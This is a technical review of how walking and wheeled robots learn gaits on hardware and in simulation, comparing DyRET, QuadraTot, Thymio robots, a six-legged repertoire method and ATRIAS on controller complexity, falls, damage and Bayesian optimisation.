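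The team ran one search for speed alone and one for stability alone, each with 128 trials, and a third for both goals with 256 trials. The speed search used the longest steps from the start and then steadily raised the step frequency. Speed rose throughout, while stability fell for most of the search. The stability search quickly reduced the frequency to its minimum and ended with gaits too slow to be useful. The combined search found a range of gaits between these extremes, although its fastest gait was slightly slower than the fastest from the speed search.

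The team didn't count falls, but judged from the stability scores that the fastest gaits would tip over easily. A few days later, they ran the best gait from the speed search ten more times, and its speed and stability varied fairly little. Frequent falls would presumably have made the results more erratic, so the robot probably stayed upright most of the time with this gait on the laboratory floor. The concern was what would happen if the friction or the robot's weight distribution changed slightly, and the team left that for later work.

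In 2018, Nygaard and colleagues tested five gaits that they had evolved at the motors' normal voltage. They ran each gait ten times at that voltage and ten times at a lower voltage that reduced the motors' available speed and torque by about 20%.

| Speed at normal voltage (m/min) | Speed at reduced voltage (m/min) | Change in speed | Change in stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.64 | −2% | 8% better |
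| 2.80 | 2.62 | −7% | 6% better |
| 5.54 | 4.54 | −18% | 13% worse |
| 7.15 | 4.60 | −36% | 15% worse |
| 8.96 | 5.59 | −38% | 17% worse |

Weaker motors alone would slow a fast gait somewhat, but the two fastest gaits lost almost twice as much speed as the motors did. From watching the robot, the team thought it was stumbling or missing steps in the faster gaits. Five gaits are a small sample, and a stumble does not always lead to a fall. Still, the table supports the idea that fast gaits leave less margin for error, so a goal that favours speed alone should lead to riskier gaits even with the same controller.

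Adding stability as a goal doesn't necessarily make learning much safer. NSGA-II keeps gaits at both ends of the Pareto front, including the fastest and shakiest, and makes altered copies of them. This may be why the robot fell at 50% complexity even though stability was one of the goals. The benefit comes mainly at the end, when the engineers can choose a steadier gait. A single score that combined speed with a heavy penalty for falling might steer the search away from the fastest gaits sooner, but the engineers would have to decide in advance how to weigh speed against stability.

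In the 2016 study, the robot with the older controller fell or finished a trial with its body tilted about every 30 minutes. Trials took up to 50 seconds, so this happened in about one trial in 36. At that rate, it would have happened about ten times in the 384 trials at 0 and 20% in 2019, but the team reported no falls. The comparison is loose because the robot had stronger motors and shorter trials by then, and a tilted finish isn't always a fall. Still, the newer controller had 16 parameters and the older one had seven, so more parameters don't have to mean more falls if their ranges are narrow enough.

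No DyRET experiment has varied the goal and the complexity together. Searching for speed alone and for both goals, each at 20% and 50% complexity, would show whether the risks simply add up or make each other worse. They may well make each other worse, since narrow ranges would stop a search for speed before it reached the most dangerous gaits.

### Later experiments on the robot

Nygaard and colleagues' next hardware study, in 2020, was much larger, with ten searches of 256 trials each, five on a hard carpet and five on a soft one. The algorithm also adjusted the lengths of the upper and lower legs, which added two parameters. Nearly all the gait ranges matched the 20% setting, and the team lowered the maximum frequency from 1.5 to 1 step per second. The 20% setting fits the simulated results well, because 256 trials is between 128, where 10% was best, and 512, where about 30% was best.

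In these searches, the hypervolume levelled off in fewer than 100 trials on the hard carpet but kept improving slightly until the end on the soft carpet. Even with the cautious ranges, some gaits on the hard carpet exceeded 15 m per minute. The fastest gait of 2018 reached about 9 m per minute, but the team had capped the commanded speed then and the robot had weaker motors.

The gaits above 15 m per minute must have been near the limit of what the ranges allowed. The longest possible stride was 250 mm, which at one step per second gives 15 m per minute, plus a little extra because the body keeps moving while each foot is in the air. The search had evidently moved towards the fastest gaits available until the limits on stride and frequency stopped it. If the team had used the 50% ranges and the old maximum frequency, favouring speed in the same way could have led to much riskier gaits.

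The 2020 paper gives no count of falls or repairs, so it can't confirm the clean record from 2019, but it does contain indirect evidence that the robot stayed in reasonable condition. The team alternated between the carpets so that wear would affect both equally. On each carpet, the first and last searches both produced gaits that were among the best overall, whereas serious cumulative damage would have put the later searches at a disadvantage. The robot could still have fallen without lasting harm, or broken and been repaired well. The operator could also repeat or discard a trial after an unexpected event, such as the operator tripping, so the recorded scores are not a complete log of what happened to the robot.

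After the carpet study, the team took DyRET outdoors in Australia. They used the adjustable controller again but kept the gait fixed and let the robot change only the length of its legs. According to Nygaard, the team considered adapting the gait too, but the robot identified the terrain partly through its own sensors, and changing the gait would have changed those measurements. The outdoor work therefore does not show how much freedom a gait search can safely have on rough ground, and the team's expectation that higher complexity would be more useful on harder terrain remains untested on the robot.

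No other group appears to have repeated the complexity experiment. The robot's designs, software and simulation model are public, so another team could rerun the simulated searches without building anything. They could use one population size throughout and record every fall, which would show how quickly falls increase between 20 and 50% complexity, at least in the simulator. Counting repairs would still require a physical robot.

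## Neural networks evolved directly on robots: QuadraTot and wheeled robots

Experiments with neural networks suggest that a freer controller does not always make learning on a robot riskier and less productive, although DyRET fell and needed repairs when Nygaard and colleagues widened its parameter ranges to 50%. A neural network is a set of simple computing units, called neurons, joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. With enough weights, it can produce far more varied movements than a formula with a few settings. On QuadraTot, a four-legged robot at Cornell University, networks learned faster gaits than a simpler controller did in a similar number of trials. On small wheeled robots, networks learned from random starting points for many hours without any reported damage.

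### Faster gaits from a freer controller

QuadraTot has nine joints, two in each leg and one that twists the body along its midline. It measures about 40 cm from one leg to the opposite one when it crouches. In *Evolving Robot Gaits in Hardware* (2011), Yosinski and five co-authors compared two kinds of controller, running every trial on the physical robot.

One controller was a parameterised gait, a formula for the leg movements with adjustable settings. The team tuned these settings with six strategies, one of which tried random settings as a baseline. All six improved on a gait the team had designed by hand, but only two beat the baseline. One was the Nelder-Mead simplex, which compares a small cluster of candidates and moves the worst one. The other fitted a linear model to past scores.

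The other controller was a neural network evolved by HyperNEAT, an algorithm that generates a network's weights from a geometric pattern. It produced gaits nearly nine times as fast as the hand-designed one. In *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, Lee, Yosinski and colleagues (2013) report that the fastest network gait reached 9.7 cm per second and the fastest parameterised gait 5.8. The networks had 180 trials per run and the parameterised gaits 153, so the extra trials probably explain little of the difference in speed.

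The search method may explain more of the gap between HyperNEAT and the parameterised gait. HyperNEAT evolved a population of nine candidates over 20 generations, while the strategies for the parameterised gait mostly made local changes to existing candidates. Three of those strategies did no better than random choice, so a stronger search for the parameterised gait might have narrowed the gap. The result still shows that an expressive controller can outperform a simpler one with few trials on hardware, which the DyRET results alone would not suggest.

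### How HyperNEAT generates a network

QuadraTot's network has three layers, each a grid of 3 × 4 neurons. The input layer receives the nine joint angles from the previous command, plus a sine wave and a cosine wave for rhythm. The output layer gives the next nine joint angles. Because the input angles are commanded rather than measured, the network gets no feedback about what the robot is doing. Its expressiveness comes from having more parameters and a wider range of possible functions.

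Eleven inputs connected to 12 middle neurons, and those 12 connected to nine outputs, make 132 + 108 = 240 weights. A search with a direct encoding would store and alter each weight separately. HyperNEAT instead evolves a second, usually much smaller network that calculates the weights. Researchers call it a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. For every possible connection, it takes the grid positions of the two neurons and returns a weight:

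w = f(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

If the result is below a threshold, HyperNEAT sets the weight to zero, which removes the connection.

The function f is a combination of simple mathematical functions, and these create the regular patterns. As a simplified example, suppose the weight that carries the rhythm to each leg depends only on the leg's position, with x = −1 on the left, x = 1 on the right, y = 1 at the front and y = −1 at the back. Let the CPPN compute

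w = a × exp(−x²) × sin(πy/2)

The first function gives the same value for x = −1 and x = 1, so the left and right legs match. The second changes sign between front and back. Both front legs therefore get a weight of 0.37a and both back legs get −0.37a, so the two pairs swing in opposite directions. Doubling a makes all four legs swing more strongly but keeps them coordinated. With a direct encoding, the search would need four matching changes to do the same, and changing one leg alone would probably make the robot twist or stumble.

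This makes the search for a controller easier, because a few numbers in the CPPN can set hundreds of weights in the network. The CPPN also starts small and gains nodes and links during the search, so the first patterns tend to be simple. Clune, Beckmann and colleagues found that HyperNEAT far outperformed a direct encoding on a simulated four-legged robot (*Evolving coordinated quadruped gaits with the HyperNEAT generative encoding*, 2009). They attributed its success to changes that affect the whole controller at once, which keeps the legs coordinated.

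HyperNEAT's regular patterns also make parameter count a poor guide to a network's safety. The weights are far from independent, and many different sets of weights produce similar movements. If each of 240 weights were instead independently safe over 90% of its range, a random network would be safe with probability 0.9^240, or about 1 in 100 billion, and no search could learn anything on hardware at those odds.

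HyperNEAT's preference for patterns could be a handicap when the best solution is irregular, such as when one leg is weaker than the others. Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) point out in *On the performance of indirect encoding across the continuum of regularity* that earlier successes of indirect encodings such as HyperNEAT came from problems that were highly regular or of unspecified regularity. Walking on a flat floor is a very regular problem for an undamaged four-legged robot, so QuadraTot favoured HyperNEAT in that respect.

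### What the motors could take

Coordinated gaits could still strain the servos. Each of QuadraTot's servos switches itself off if its current, temperature, torque or position exceeds a limit. Lee and colleagues report that this happened "frequently and inconsistently", and that evolved gaits caused many of the shutdowns by demanding too much torque. The shutdowns protected the motors but added a lot of noise to the scores. A promising gait could score badly because one servo had cut out, then score well on the next attempt.

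Shen, Yosinski and colleagues (2012) write in *Learning Fast Quadruped Robot Gaits with the RL PoWER Spline Parameterization* that extremely "fierce" gaits tend to overload the servos or flip the robot. Such gaits also caused data loss, because the ceiling camera lost track of the single light on the robot's back. The team replaced that light with a cluster of three tilted outwards.

The network's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, and the controller scales them to each joint's allowed range, so no set of weights can command an angle outside it. In the later studies, the limits were −85° to 60° for the inner leg joints, −113° to 39° for the outer leg joints and −28° to 28° for the midline joint. These limits kept parts of the body from colliding.

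The 2011 controller also calculated 160 positions per second and combined each block of four into one command. Without this step, more gaits would have required a servo to jump between its extremes 40 times a second. Even with this step, the sine wave that set the rhythm ran at 4.2 cycles per second. An inner leg joint swinging through its full range at that rate would have to turn at about 1,200° per second.

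Shen and colleagues added a rule for pairs of joints, because two angles that are each acceptable can together overload the motors. Each servo position is a number from 0 to 1023, and the rule requires the inner and outer positions of a leg to add up to at least 730. If a gait commands 300 and 350, the controller changes them to add up to 730, perhaps to 340 and 390. The rule excludes roughly 38% of the leg positions that the separate joint limits allow. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a looser limit might allow faster gaits.

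None of this shows whether the networks were riskier for the robot than the simpler controllers. Neither follow-up paper nor Yosinski's summary of the 2011 study reports how many shutdowns, flips or discarded trials occurred with any method. QuadraTot therefore provides good evidence of how well an expressive controller can perform with few trials, but only a rough description of the risk.

### A simpler controller takes the lead

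In 2012, Shen and colleagues tried a controller with far fewer parameters than the network. A spline through three adjustable points set each servo's movement. The team left the midline joint unused, so the controller needed 24 parameters for eight servos. Each servo repeated its curve every 1.8 seconds. The search method, RL PoWER, added random variations to the settings that had scored best so far.

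The team ran three searches of 300 trials each, again entirely on the robot. The fastest gait reached about 11.1 cm per second. Shen and colleagues report that this is 16.3% faster than the best HyperNEAT gait from 2011, although the difference between their published speeds is about 14%. They also describe the new gaits as more repeatable and less taxing on the robot.

The simpler controller's lead is less certain than that comparison suggests. The best gaits from its three searches averaged 7.6 cm per second, compared with 6.3 for three HyperNEAT searches. The printed standard deviations, 2.1 and 1.3, give a standard error of about 1.4 for the difference, slightly larger than the difference itself. Those deviations also look too small for three searches with such high best speeds, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

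By the 2012 study, the robot also had stronger servos in some joints, printed boots to stop its feet slipping and the new rule for joint pairs, while the earlier HyperNEAT searches had each used 120 fewer trials. The rule alone could have made the gaits gentler. The 2012 study therefore doesn't overturn the 2011 result, but it suggests that 24 well-chosen parameters can match a network of 240 weights within a few hundred trials.

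### Moving the search into simulation

Lee and colleagues then ran a much larger HyperNEAT search in a simulator. A group at the University of Oslo had built the simulator for QuadraTot and used it to evolve gaits with a simple encoding, which forced the legs into patterns the researchers had chosen. The table shows the fastest gait from each method on the Cornell robot.

| Controller | Where the search ran | Trials per search | Fastest gait on the robot (cm/s) |
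|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised gait | Robot | 153 | 5.8 |
| HyperNEAT network | Robot | 180 | 9.7 |
| Splines with RL PoWER | Robot | 300 | 11.1 |
| Simple encoding with fixed patterns | Simulator | 60,000 | 13.8 |
| HyperNEAT network | Simulator | 40,000 | 14.5 |

HyperNEAT's fastest gait was about 49% faster than its fastest in 2011. The larger number of trials was probably the main reason. When Lee and colleagues limited the simulated searches to 180 trials, the resulting gaits averaged only 7.9 cm per second in simulation, not significantly better than the gaits evolved on the robot. With 40,000 trials, the average rose to 25.4 cm per second. Lower noise in the simulator may also have helped a little.

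Lee and colleagues had also reduced the strain the gaits put on the motors. They slowed the rhythm from 4.2 to 0.64 cycles per second, took the computer off the robot to save weight and penalised rapid movements. If the servos in a leg changed direction more than 1.67 times per second on average, the search multiplied the gait's distance by e^(1.67 − frequency). At 2.67 changes per second, a gait was credited with 37% of its distance.

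The simulated searches produced high-frequency gaits for a few generations before settling below the threshold. At 200 candidates per generation, that was several hundred trials, more than an entire search on the robot in 2011. A hardware search with the same penalty might have used all its trials, and overloaded many servos, before it stopped producing rapid movements. The team applied the rule for joint pairs only on the robot, because in simulation it restricted the early generations too much.

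Lee and colleagues ran 20 searches in simulation and tested the best gait from each on the robot. Most did poorly, largely because the servos were too weak and shut down, and repeated attempts to fix this failed. The simulator didn't model the servos, so the search couldn't directly rule out gaits they were unable to perform. HyperNEAT's gaits were 52% faster than those from the simple encoding in simulation, but only 5% faster on the robot.

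Even that 5% is uncertain. It is the difference between the fastest HyperNEAT gait and the best of ten runs of one gait from the simple encoding. Those ten runs averaged 12.95 cm per second on the Cornell robot, but the same gait had reached 17.8 cm per second on another copy of QuadraTot in Oslo. The floors and the material on the feet differed, and speed varied much more between the two robots than between the controllers.

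Lee and colleagues also say that regular gaits had not appeared in the earlier hardware searches, but the 2011 abstract describes the best network gaits as regular, with coordinated legs. The two papers share several authors, who may have used a stricter standard in the later one. If the hardware gaits were only loosely regular, HyperNEAT's patterns may have contributed less to the 2011 result than the method's success in simulation suggests. Lee and colleagues suspect that noise kept the search from finding regular patterns on the robot.

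### Learning on wheels

In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) evolved neural networks on small wheeled Thymio II robots. Each robot carried its own computer and learned inside a 1 m by 1 m arena with wooden walls. The algorithm, odNEAT, altered the networks' weights and could also add neurons and connections.

Unlike HyperNEAT, odNEAT uses a direct encoding, so it doesn't favour symmetrical or repeated patterns, but its networks do start small. For driving around without hitting anything, each of seven distance sensors connected directly to both wheels, for a total of 14 connections. These networks used feedback, reading the sensors and setting new wheel speeds ten times a second.

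Silva and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, a robot had to drive fast and straight while avoiding obstacles. In homing, it had to find a small target area in the middle of the arena and stay there for at least three seconds. In aggregation, three robots had to gather at the same end of the arena for at least three seconds. Each search lasted an hour and had 120 trials, and the team ran five searches for each set-up.

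Some searches started from random networks and others from networks evolved in simulation. Those that started from random networks produced capable controllers in all three tasks, but most of their trials failed.

| Task | Successful trials from a random start | Average failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Driving and avoiding obstacles | 38.0% | 74 |
| Homing | 3.7% | 116 |
| Aggregation | 11.5% | 106 |

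Starting from simulation helped only in the first task, and only when the simulator used readings recorded from the real sensors. The success rate then rose to 85.8%. When the simulator used idealised sensors, the rate fell to 9.5%, well below the rate from a random start. In the other two tasks, the starting point made no statistically significant difference.

Five searches for each combination of the three tasks and four kinds of start add up to 60 hours of learning and 7,200 trials. Silva and colleagues report no damage in that time. The two-legged robot Leo broke about once every five minutes when it learned from scratch, a rate that would mean around 720 breakages in 60 hours. The only motor faults in the wheeled study were ones the researchers simulated by limiting a wheel to 50–75% of its top speed.

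### Why the wheeled robots could afford to fail

Failed trials on a Thymio rarely put the robot at risk. A robot that drives in circles and never finds the target has failed at homing, but it has put little strain on its parts. A walking robot with a poor controller often falls over, which lowers its score and can also break something.

Most of this difference comes from the robot's body. A low robot on wheels stays upright without help from its controller, and it stops safely if the wheels stop. The network controls only two wheel speeds, which the software keeps between full reverse and full forward. The worst likely outcome is that the robot drives into a wall or another robot, and a light robot moving slowly hits with little force. In the obstacle task, a collision reduced the score for that moment to zero, so the search could learn from collisions with little risk of damage.

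A random network could still cause some wear by reversing the wheels up to ten times a second or pushing against a wall for a whole 30-second trial. Meijdam blamed reversals of this kind for Leo's broken gears, but those gears also had to move heavy legs and survive thousands of falls, while a Thymio's motors only move a small robot. Wheels alone don't make random trials safe, because a heavy, fast vehicle with the same network could do serious harm.

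Silva and colleagues are concerned that if the method were used outside the laboratory, poor controllers would disrupt the robot's work. For example, if several robots are pushing an object together, one that switches to a worse controller can spoil the whole group's effort. They suggest that robots decide for themselves when to start learning again, instead of testing new controllers at regular intervals.

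### How far the body and regularity matter

In these experiments, whether a bad trial did harm seems to have depended more on the robot's body than on the regularity of its network. The wheeled robots had no built-in regularity and failed in most trials from random starts, apparently without damage. QuadraTot's networks had patterns that coordinated the legs, but they often required more torque than the servos could supply. A symmetrical pattern can make an overload worse, because one bad change to the CPPN can affect all four legs at once.

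Regularity mainly helps a search find good gaits in fewer trials, which indirectly lowers the risk by giving the robot fewer chances to fall. But this benefit is uncertain on hardware, because none of the methods tested on QuadraTot was a neural network with a direct encoding. The clear comparison between direct and indirect encodings comes from simulation, where servos don't shut down.

DyRET's fixed stepping rules impose a stricter regularity than HyperNEAT does, because they prevent many dangerous movements, while HyperNEAT only makes coordinated movements more likely. A designer who wants regularity to protect the robot therefore probably needs fixed movement rules or command limits like QuadraTot's.

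A controller's expressiveness still affects safety when the body stays the same, as DyRET's falls suggest, but it predicts danger poorly across different robots. A network with hundreds of weights may be harmless on a slow wheeled robot, while a 16-parameter gait can break a tall walking one.

Researchers can therefore make the hardware safer instead of making the controller more cautious. After the repeated shutdowns on QuadraTot, Lee and colleagues planned to move to Aracna, another four-legged robot. Its designers, who included Yosinski, put all the motors in the body instead of the legs and gave them better leverage, so that each motor would need less torque for the same movement.

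## Searching widely in simulation and narrowly on the robot

Engineers can also let most of the bad trials happen in a simulator, where a fall breaks nothing. In 2019, Nygaard and colleagues suggested in a single sentence that a complex controller could be used in simulation and a simpler one on the robot. The Oslo group had already tested a freer controller in simulation. By then, two other groups had gone further, using the same controller in both settings and relying on simulation to decide which of its many configurations the robot should try.

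### DyRET's controller for simulation

Nordmoen, Ellefsen and Glette (2018), in *Combining MAP-Elites and Incremental Evolution to Generate Gaits*, used a controller that directly sets the angle of each of DyRET's 12 rotating joints. Every joint swings back and forth once per gait cycle. The team fixed the timing of the swings and let the search change only their size, using three versions of the controller. With three parameters, all four legs make the same movements. With six, the left legs can move differently from the right, and with 12, the controller sets the size of each joint's swing separately.

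The joint-angle controller is complex despite having only 12 parameters, because it has no built-in rules for coordinating the feet on the ground. The search has to find swings that happen to work together. The controller that the Oslo team later ran on the robot has 16 parameters, but its built-in rules handle this coordination.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, builds a repertoire, which is a collection of different behaviours, each the best found of its kind. Nordmoen and colleagues sorted gaits into a grid of cells by speed and rate of turning. The algorithm simulates a gait and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse gait. It then picks a stored gait at random, alters a copy and repeats the process. A gait scored better the longer it stayed upright, with a bonus for steadiness, so even gaits that fell could be ranked.

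Each search used 30,000 simulated trials of up to 10 seconds. DyRET needed 30 seconds per trial in 2020, and at that rate the same search would have taken 250 hours on the robot, plus time for repairs.

The 12-parameter version filled far more of the grid than the other two, but its gaits were less steady on average. The three-parameter version found steady gaits almost at once and then hardly improved. The random starting gaits filled about the same number of cells in every version, counting only gaits that stayed upright, but those with 12 parameters were much less steady. The team also tried starting with few parameters and unlocking more during the search. These searches found steady gaits early and then spread across more of the grid, though average steadiness fell after each unlocking. Nordmoen and colleagues left tests on the physical robot for later work.

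### What is lost between two controllers

A simpler controller may be unable to reproduce the gait found with the complex one. Suppose the 12-parameter search finds a gait that turns left by swinging the right hips through 20° and the left hips through 10°. The three-parameter version has a single swing angle for all four hips. With that angle set to 15°, the robot would walk straight ahead.

The two controllers may not have the same kind of parameters. The joint-angle controller stores the size of each swing, while the 16-parameter controller stores points on the path of a foot. An engineer could trace the simulated feet and fit a path to the traces, but this would produce a new gait that would need its own tests.

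DyRET's adjustable controller avoids this translation because it has the same parameters at every complexity. However, its narrower ranges at lower complexity can still exclude a gait found at higher complexity. If a simulated search at 100% complexity puts the front ground point at −120 mm, the nearest position available at 20% is 0 mm. That 120 mm shift changes the stride and probably the balance too.

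A team could repeat the simulated search with the simpler controller and start the robot from those results. The robot would then have a suitable starting point, but it would gain nothing directly from the search with the complex controller. The engineers would only have learned from that search how much performance they were giving up.

The alternative is to keep the complex controller on the robot and narrow the list of settings that the robot tries. This requires combining a simulator's predictions with a handful of real trials, which Bayesian optimisation does well.

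### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

Bayesian optimisation predicts the score of every possible setting, then repeatedly picks a promising one, runs it on the robot and updates the predictions with the result.

The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The model assumes that similar settings will get similar scores. A function called the kernel measures the similarity, and a common choice is

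k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between the two settings and s is the uncertainty before any trials. The length scale, l, controls how far the influence of a result reaches.

The update is easiest to follow after a single trial. Let m be the initial guess for every setting, y the score that the robot achieved, and r = k/s² the similarity between the tested setting and some other setting x. If there is no measurement noise, then

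μ(x) = m + r(y − m)  and  σ(x) = s√(1 − r²)

A very similar setting has r close to 1, so its prediction moves almost all the way to the measured score and its uncertainty nearly disappears. A very different setting has r close to 0, and its prediction and uncertainty hardly change. With more trials, the calculation also accounts for similarities among the tested settings, so two nearly identical trials don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Allowing for noise keeps one lucky trial from moving the predictions too far.

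The program chooses the next trial by weighing how well a setting is predicted to perform against how much the program could learn from testing it. One widely used rule picks the setting x with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted performance, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets.

Suppose a robot's only setting is its step length. The initial guess is a speed of 4 m per minute for every step length, with an uncertainty of 2 and a length scale of 5 cm. The robot tries 10 cm steps and reaches 6 m per minute. The table compares two candidates for the next trial.

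| Step length | Predicted speed (m/min) | Uncertainty | Total with κ = 1 | Total with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 5.85 | 0.77 | 6.62 | 7.38 |
| 20 cm | 4.27 | 1.98 | 6.25 | 8.23 |

With κ = 1, the program chooses the small change to 12 cm. With κ = 2, it chooses 20 cm, mainly because its predictions for steps that long are so uncertain. Trying such steps could damage a robot that falls easily. The basic method has no safety limit, although some later versions add one.

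The method also struggles with many parameters, because each trial then provides little information about most other settings. If the length scale is half of every parameter's range, a typical pair of random settings has a similarity of about 0.5 with two parameters and about 0.000006 with 36. A simulator can help by supplying better initial guesses or a better measure of similarity.

### A repertoire of 13,000 gaits

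In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used both kinds of help on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Its controller has 36 parameters, which set the size, timing and duration of each joint's movements. Even if every parameter could take only five values, there would be about 10²⁵ possible controllers.

The team first ran the MAP-Elites algorithm in simulation, classifying each gait by the share of time each of the six legs spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible kinds of gait. The algorithm found working examples of about 13,000 of them and kept only the fastest of each kind. Building one such collection took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on a multi-core computer. On the physical robot, at about eight seconds per trial, it would have taken ten years.

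The robot then searched only the stored gaits. In place of a single initial guess, each gait started with its simulated speed, and the Gaussian process modelled the errors in those speeds:

μ(x) = simulated speed of x + predicted error at x

The program also measured the similarity of gaits by how they used the legs, so it searched six dimensions instead of 36. If a gait that relied heavily on one leg did badly, the program lowered its predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg, without needing to identify what was wrong with the leg.

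An example shows how this moves the search away from gaits similar to one that failed. Suppose the repertoire predicts 0.30 m/s for one gait, 0.28 for a near neighbour and 0.25 for a gait that uses the legs very differently. The robot tries the first and reaches only 0.10, an error of −0.20. Cully and colleagues used a slightly different kernel from the one above. With a length scale of 0.4, their kernel gives a similarity of about 0.75 to a gait one cell away, so the neighbour's prediction drops by 0.15 to 0.13. The very different gait is at a distance of 1, where the similarity is only 0.06, so its prediction stays near 0.24. The robot will therefore probably try that gait next.

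The search stopped when a tested gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any remaining gait. Cully and colleagues tested the robot intact, with four kinds of leg damage and with a makeshift repair. They ran 40 searches for each condition, using eight separately built repertoires, and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds for the searches.

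| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait from the repertoire (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The intact robot needed a median of three trials and the damaged robot eight. Few of the methods tried on DyRET or QuadraTot could have achieved much in so few trials. The search still worked on the damaged robot even though the repertoires all came from simulations of an undamaged one, so the damaged legs made the reality gap much larger than usual.

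Cully and colleagues identify the reduction to a small space of behaviours as the key component of the method. Standard Bayesian optimisation on the 36 original parameters failed to find working controllers, so the search method alone doesn't explain this success. The method also needs few sensors, since the robot only has to measure its speed. *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot* (2021) contrasts this with methods that learn a detailed model of the robot's movement. One such method needed 48 sensor values for a robot with 18 joint commands, more than many robots can supply.

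The experiments are weaker evidence about safety. A repertoire leaves out gaits that fail in simulation, which should remove many risky trials, but Cully and colleagues chose the gaits for speed and didn't score them on motor load. The robot also had six legs, so it could often keep at least three feet on the ground and stay upright even when a gait went badly.

### Steering the search on ATRIAS

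ATRIAS tolerates far less error. It walks on two point-like feet and can't balance on one of them without moving. In the tests it was attached to a boom, which kept it from tipping sideways as it walked in a circle. A small change in one setting can turn a good walk into a fall, which breaks the Gaussian process's assumption that similar settings get similar scores.

In *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped*, Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by changing the measure of similarity. They ran a short simulation of each of many settings and gave each setting a gait score. Each step earned one point if the swinging leg retracted far enough, one if the body's height was about the same at the start and end of the step, and one if the trunk's lean was also about the same. They added the average speed as a fourth term, totalled the scores across steps,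 and multiplied the result by the share of the simulation that the robot completed before falling.

A gait that takes six good steps at 0.5 m/s and never falls scores 6 × 3.5 = 21. If a gait takes four steps at the same speed, earns one point per step and falls halfway through, it scores 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.

The search treats two settings as similar if their gaits score about the same in simulation, however different their parameters are. If one setting that stumbles in simulation falls on the robot, the search lowers its predictions for all the others that stumble in simulation. This reduces a search over five or nine parameters to a search over one dimension, the simulated score. The search assumes that gaits with similar simulated scores will do about equally well on the robot, but not that the simulator predicts their speeds correctly.

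The team compared this search with standard Bayesian optimisation on controllers of three sizes. All the controllers use feedback, so their complexity differs mainly in the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Where tested | Random settings that walked | Search using gait scores | Standard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Robot | 10 of 100 | Walked within 3 trials in 5 of 5 runs | Walked within 20 trials in 4 of 5 runs |
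| 9 | Robot | 3 of 100 | Walked within 5 trials in 3 of 3 runs | No walking in 10 trials in any of 3 runs |
| 9 | Simulator with altered masses | Not reported | Walked within 20 trials in 96% of runs | Walked within 20 trials in 56% of runs |
| 50 | Simulator | 4% | Walked within 20 trials in all runs | Not stated |

Luck is a poor explanation for the result with nine parameters, even though there were only three runs. If 3% of random settings make the robot walk, random trials would find one within five attempts about 14% of the time, and would do so in all three runs only about 0.3% of the time. The standard search's failure is less informative, because 30 random trials would also find nothing about 40% of the time. The standard search may therefore have been no worse than chance.

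Rai and colleagues don't publish a separate count of falls, but their scoring formula treats every trial as either a walk or a fall, so all 30 trials of the standard nine-parameter search must have counted as falls. The search with gait scores had at most four falls before its first walking gait in each run, or at most 12 in total, though it may have had more later as it kept exploring. The 200 random settings in the table added 187 falls, so an unguided search could quickly wear out a robot. A trial scored as a fall wasn't always a crash, because the team could catch the robot, but an unstable gait can wear out parts even then.

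### Fifty parameters within narrow ranges

The 50-parameter controller imitates human reflexes and can produce a much richer set of movements. Rai and colleagues thought a wide search over so many parameters could be hopeless, so they found one setting that produced three or four steps before a fall and let each parameter vary by up to 25% in either direction from it.

Within those ranges, 4% of random settings produced walking in simulation. For the nine-parameter controller, 8% had succeeded on a demanding speed schedule, so the share only roughly halved with more than five times as many parameters. If the parameters were independent, each of the 50 would work over about 94% of its range, compared with about 76% for each of the nine. The tasks differed, but the comparison fits the evidence from DyRET that narrow ranges can make up for a large number of parameters.

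The richer controller also made the simulator's predictions less reliable. With five or nine parameters, a gait that kept the robot walking for five seconds usually kept it walking for 30. With 50, a gait could work in a seven-second simulation but fail later. If the search gave the gait scores too much weight, one such failure would make it avoid other high-scoring settings for several trials, including some good ones.

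Rai and colleagues therefore added a second Gaussian process to predict where the gait scores would be wrong. After each trial, they gave it the difference between the simulated and measured gait scores. A failed setting then affected only settings with a similar score and a similar predicted error. In tests, this version reached the same best result as the original in fewer trials. These tests used a longer simulation in place of the robot because the team had not finished implementing the 50-parameter controller on ATRIAS.

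### What a repertoire leaves out

Rai and colleagues accept that Cully's repertoire makes the search on hardware faster and safer, but they object that the search can't find the best gait for the real robot if the repertoire doesn't contain it. The stored gaits also depend on the goal, so a team with a repertoire built for speed may have to build a new one if it later cares about energy.

The objection is more serious because MAP-Elites keeps only the fastest gait in each cell. If two gaits use the legs in the same way and reach 0.30 and 0.29 m/s in simulation, the algorithm discards the slower one. The robot then can't switch to that gait if the faster one slips on the real floor or overloads a knee. Keeping several gaits per cell would help, and Cully and colleagues say it could be beneficial, but they kept one to limit computation.

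However, a guarantee of eventually finding the best gait is of little use when a robot can run only ten trials. After only three trials, Cully's undamaged robot walked about a third faster than with the hand-designed gait. The search may have excluded an even faster gait, but that matters less if a search over all 36 parameters would not have found any working gait in so few trials.

The ATRIAS method leaves every setting available but makes the search favour those that look good in simulation. It can still find a good gait that wrongly looks bad in simulation, but it can also choose a setting that makes the robot fall. A strict repertoire seems better when a fall could badly damage the robot and the simulator is fairly accurate. The ATRIAS method is probably better when the simulator is poor and the robot can survive some falls.

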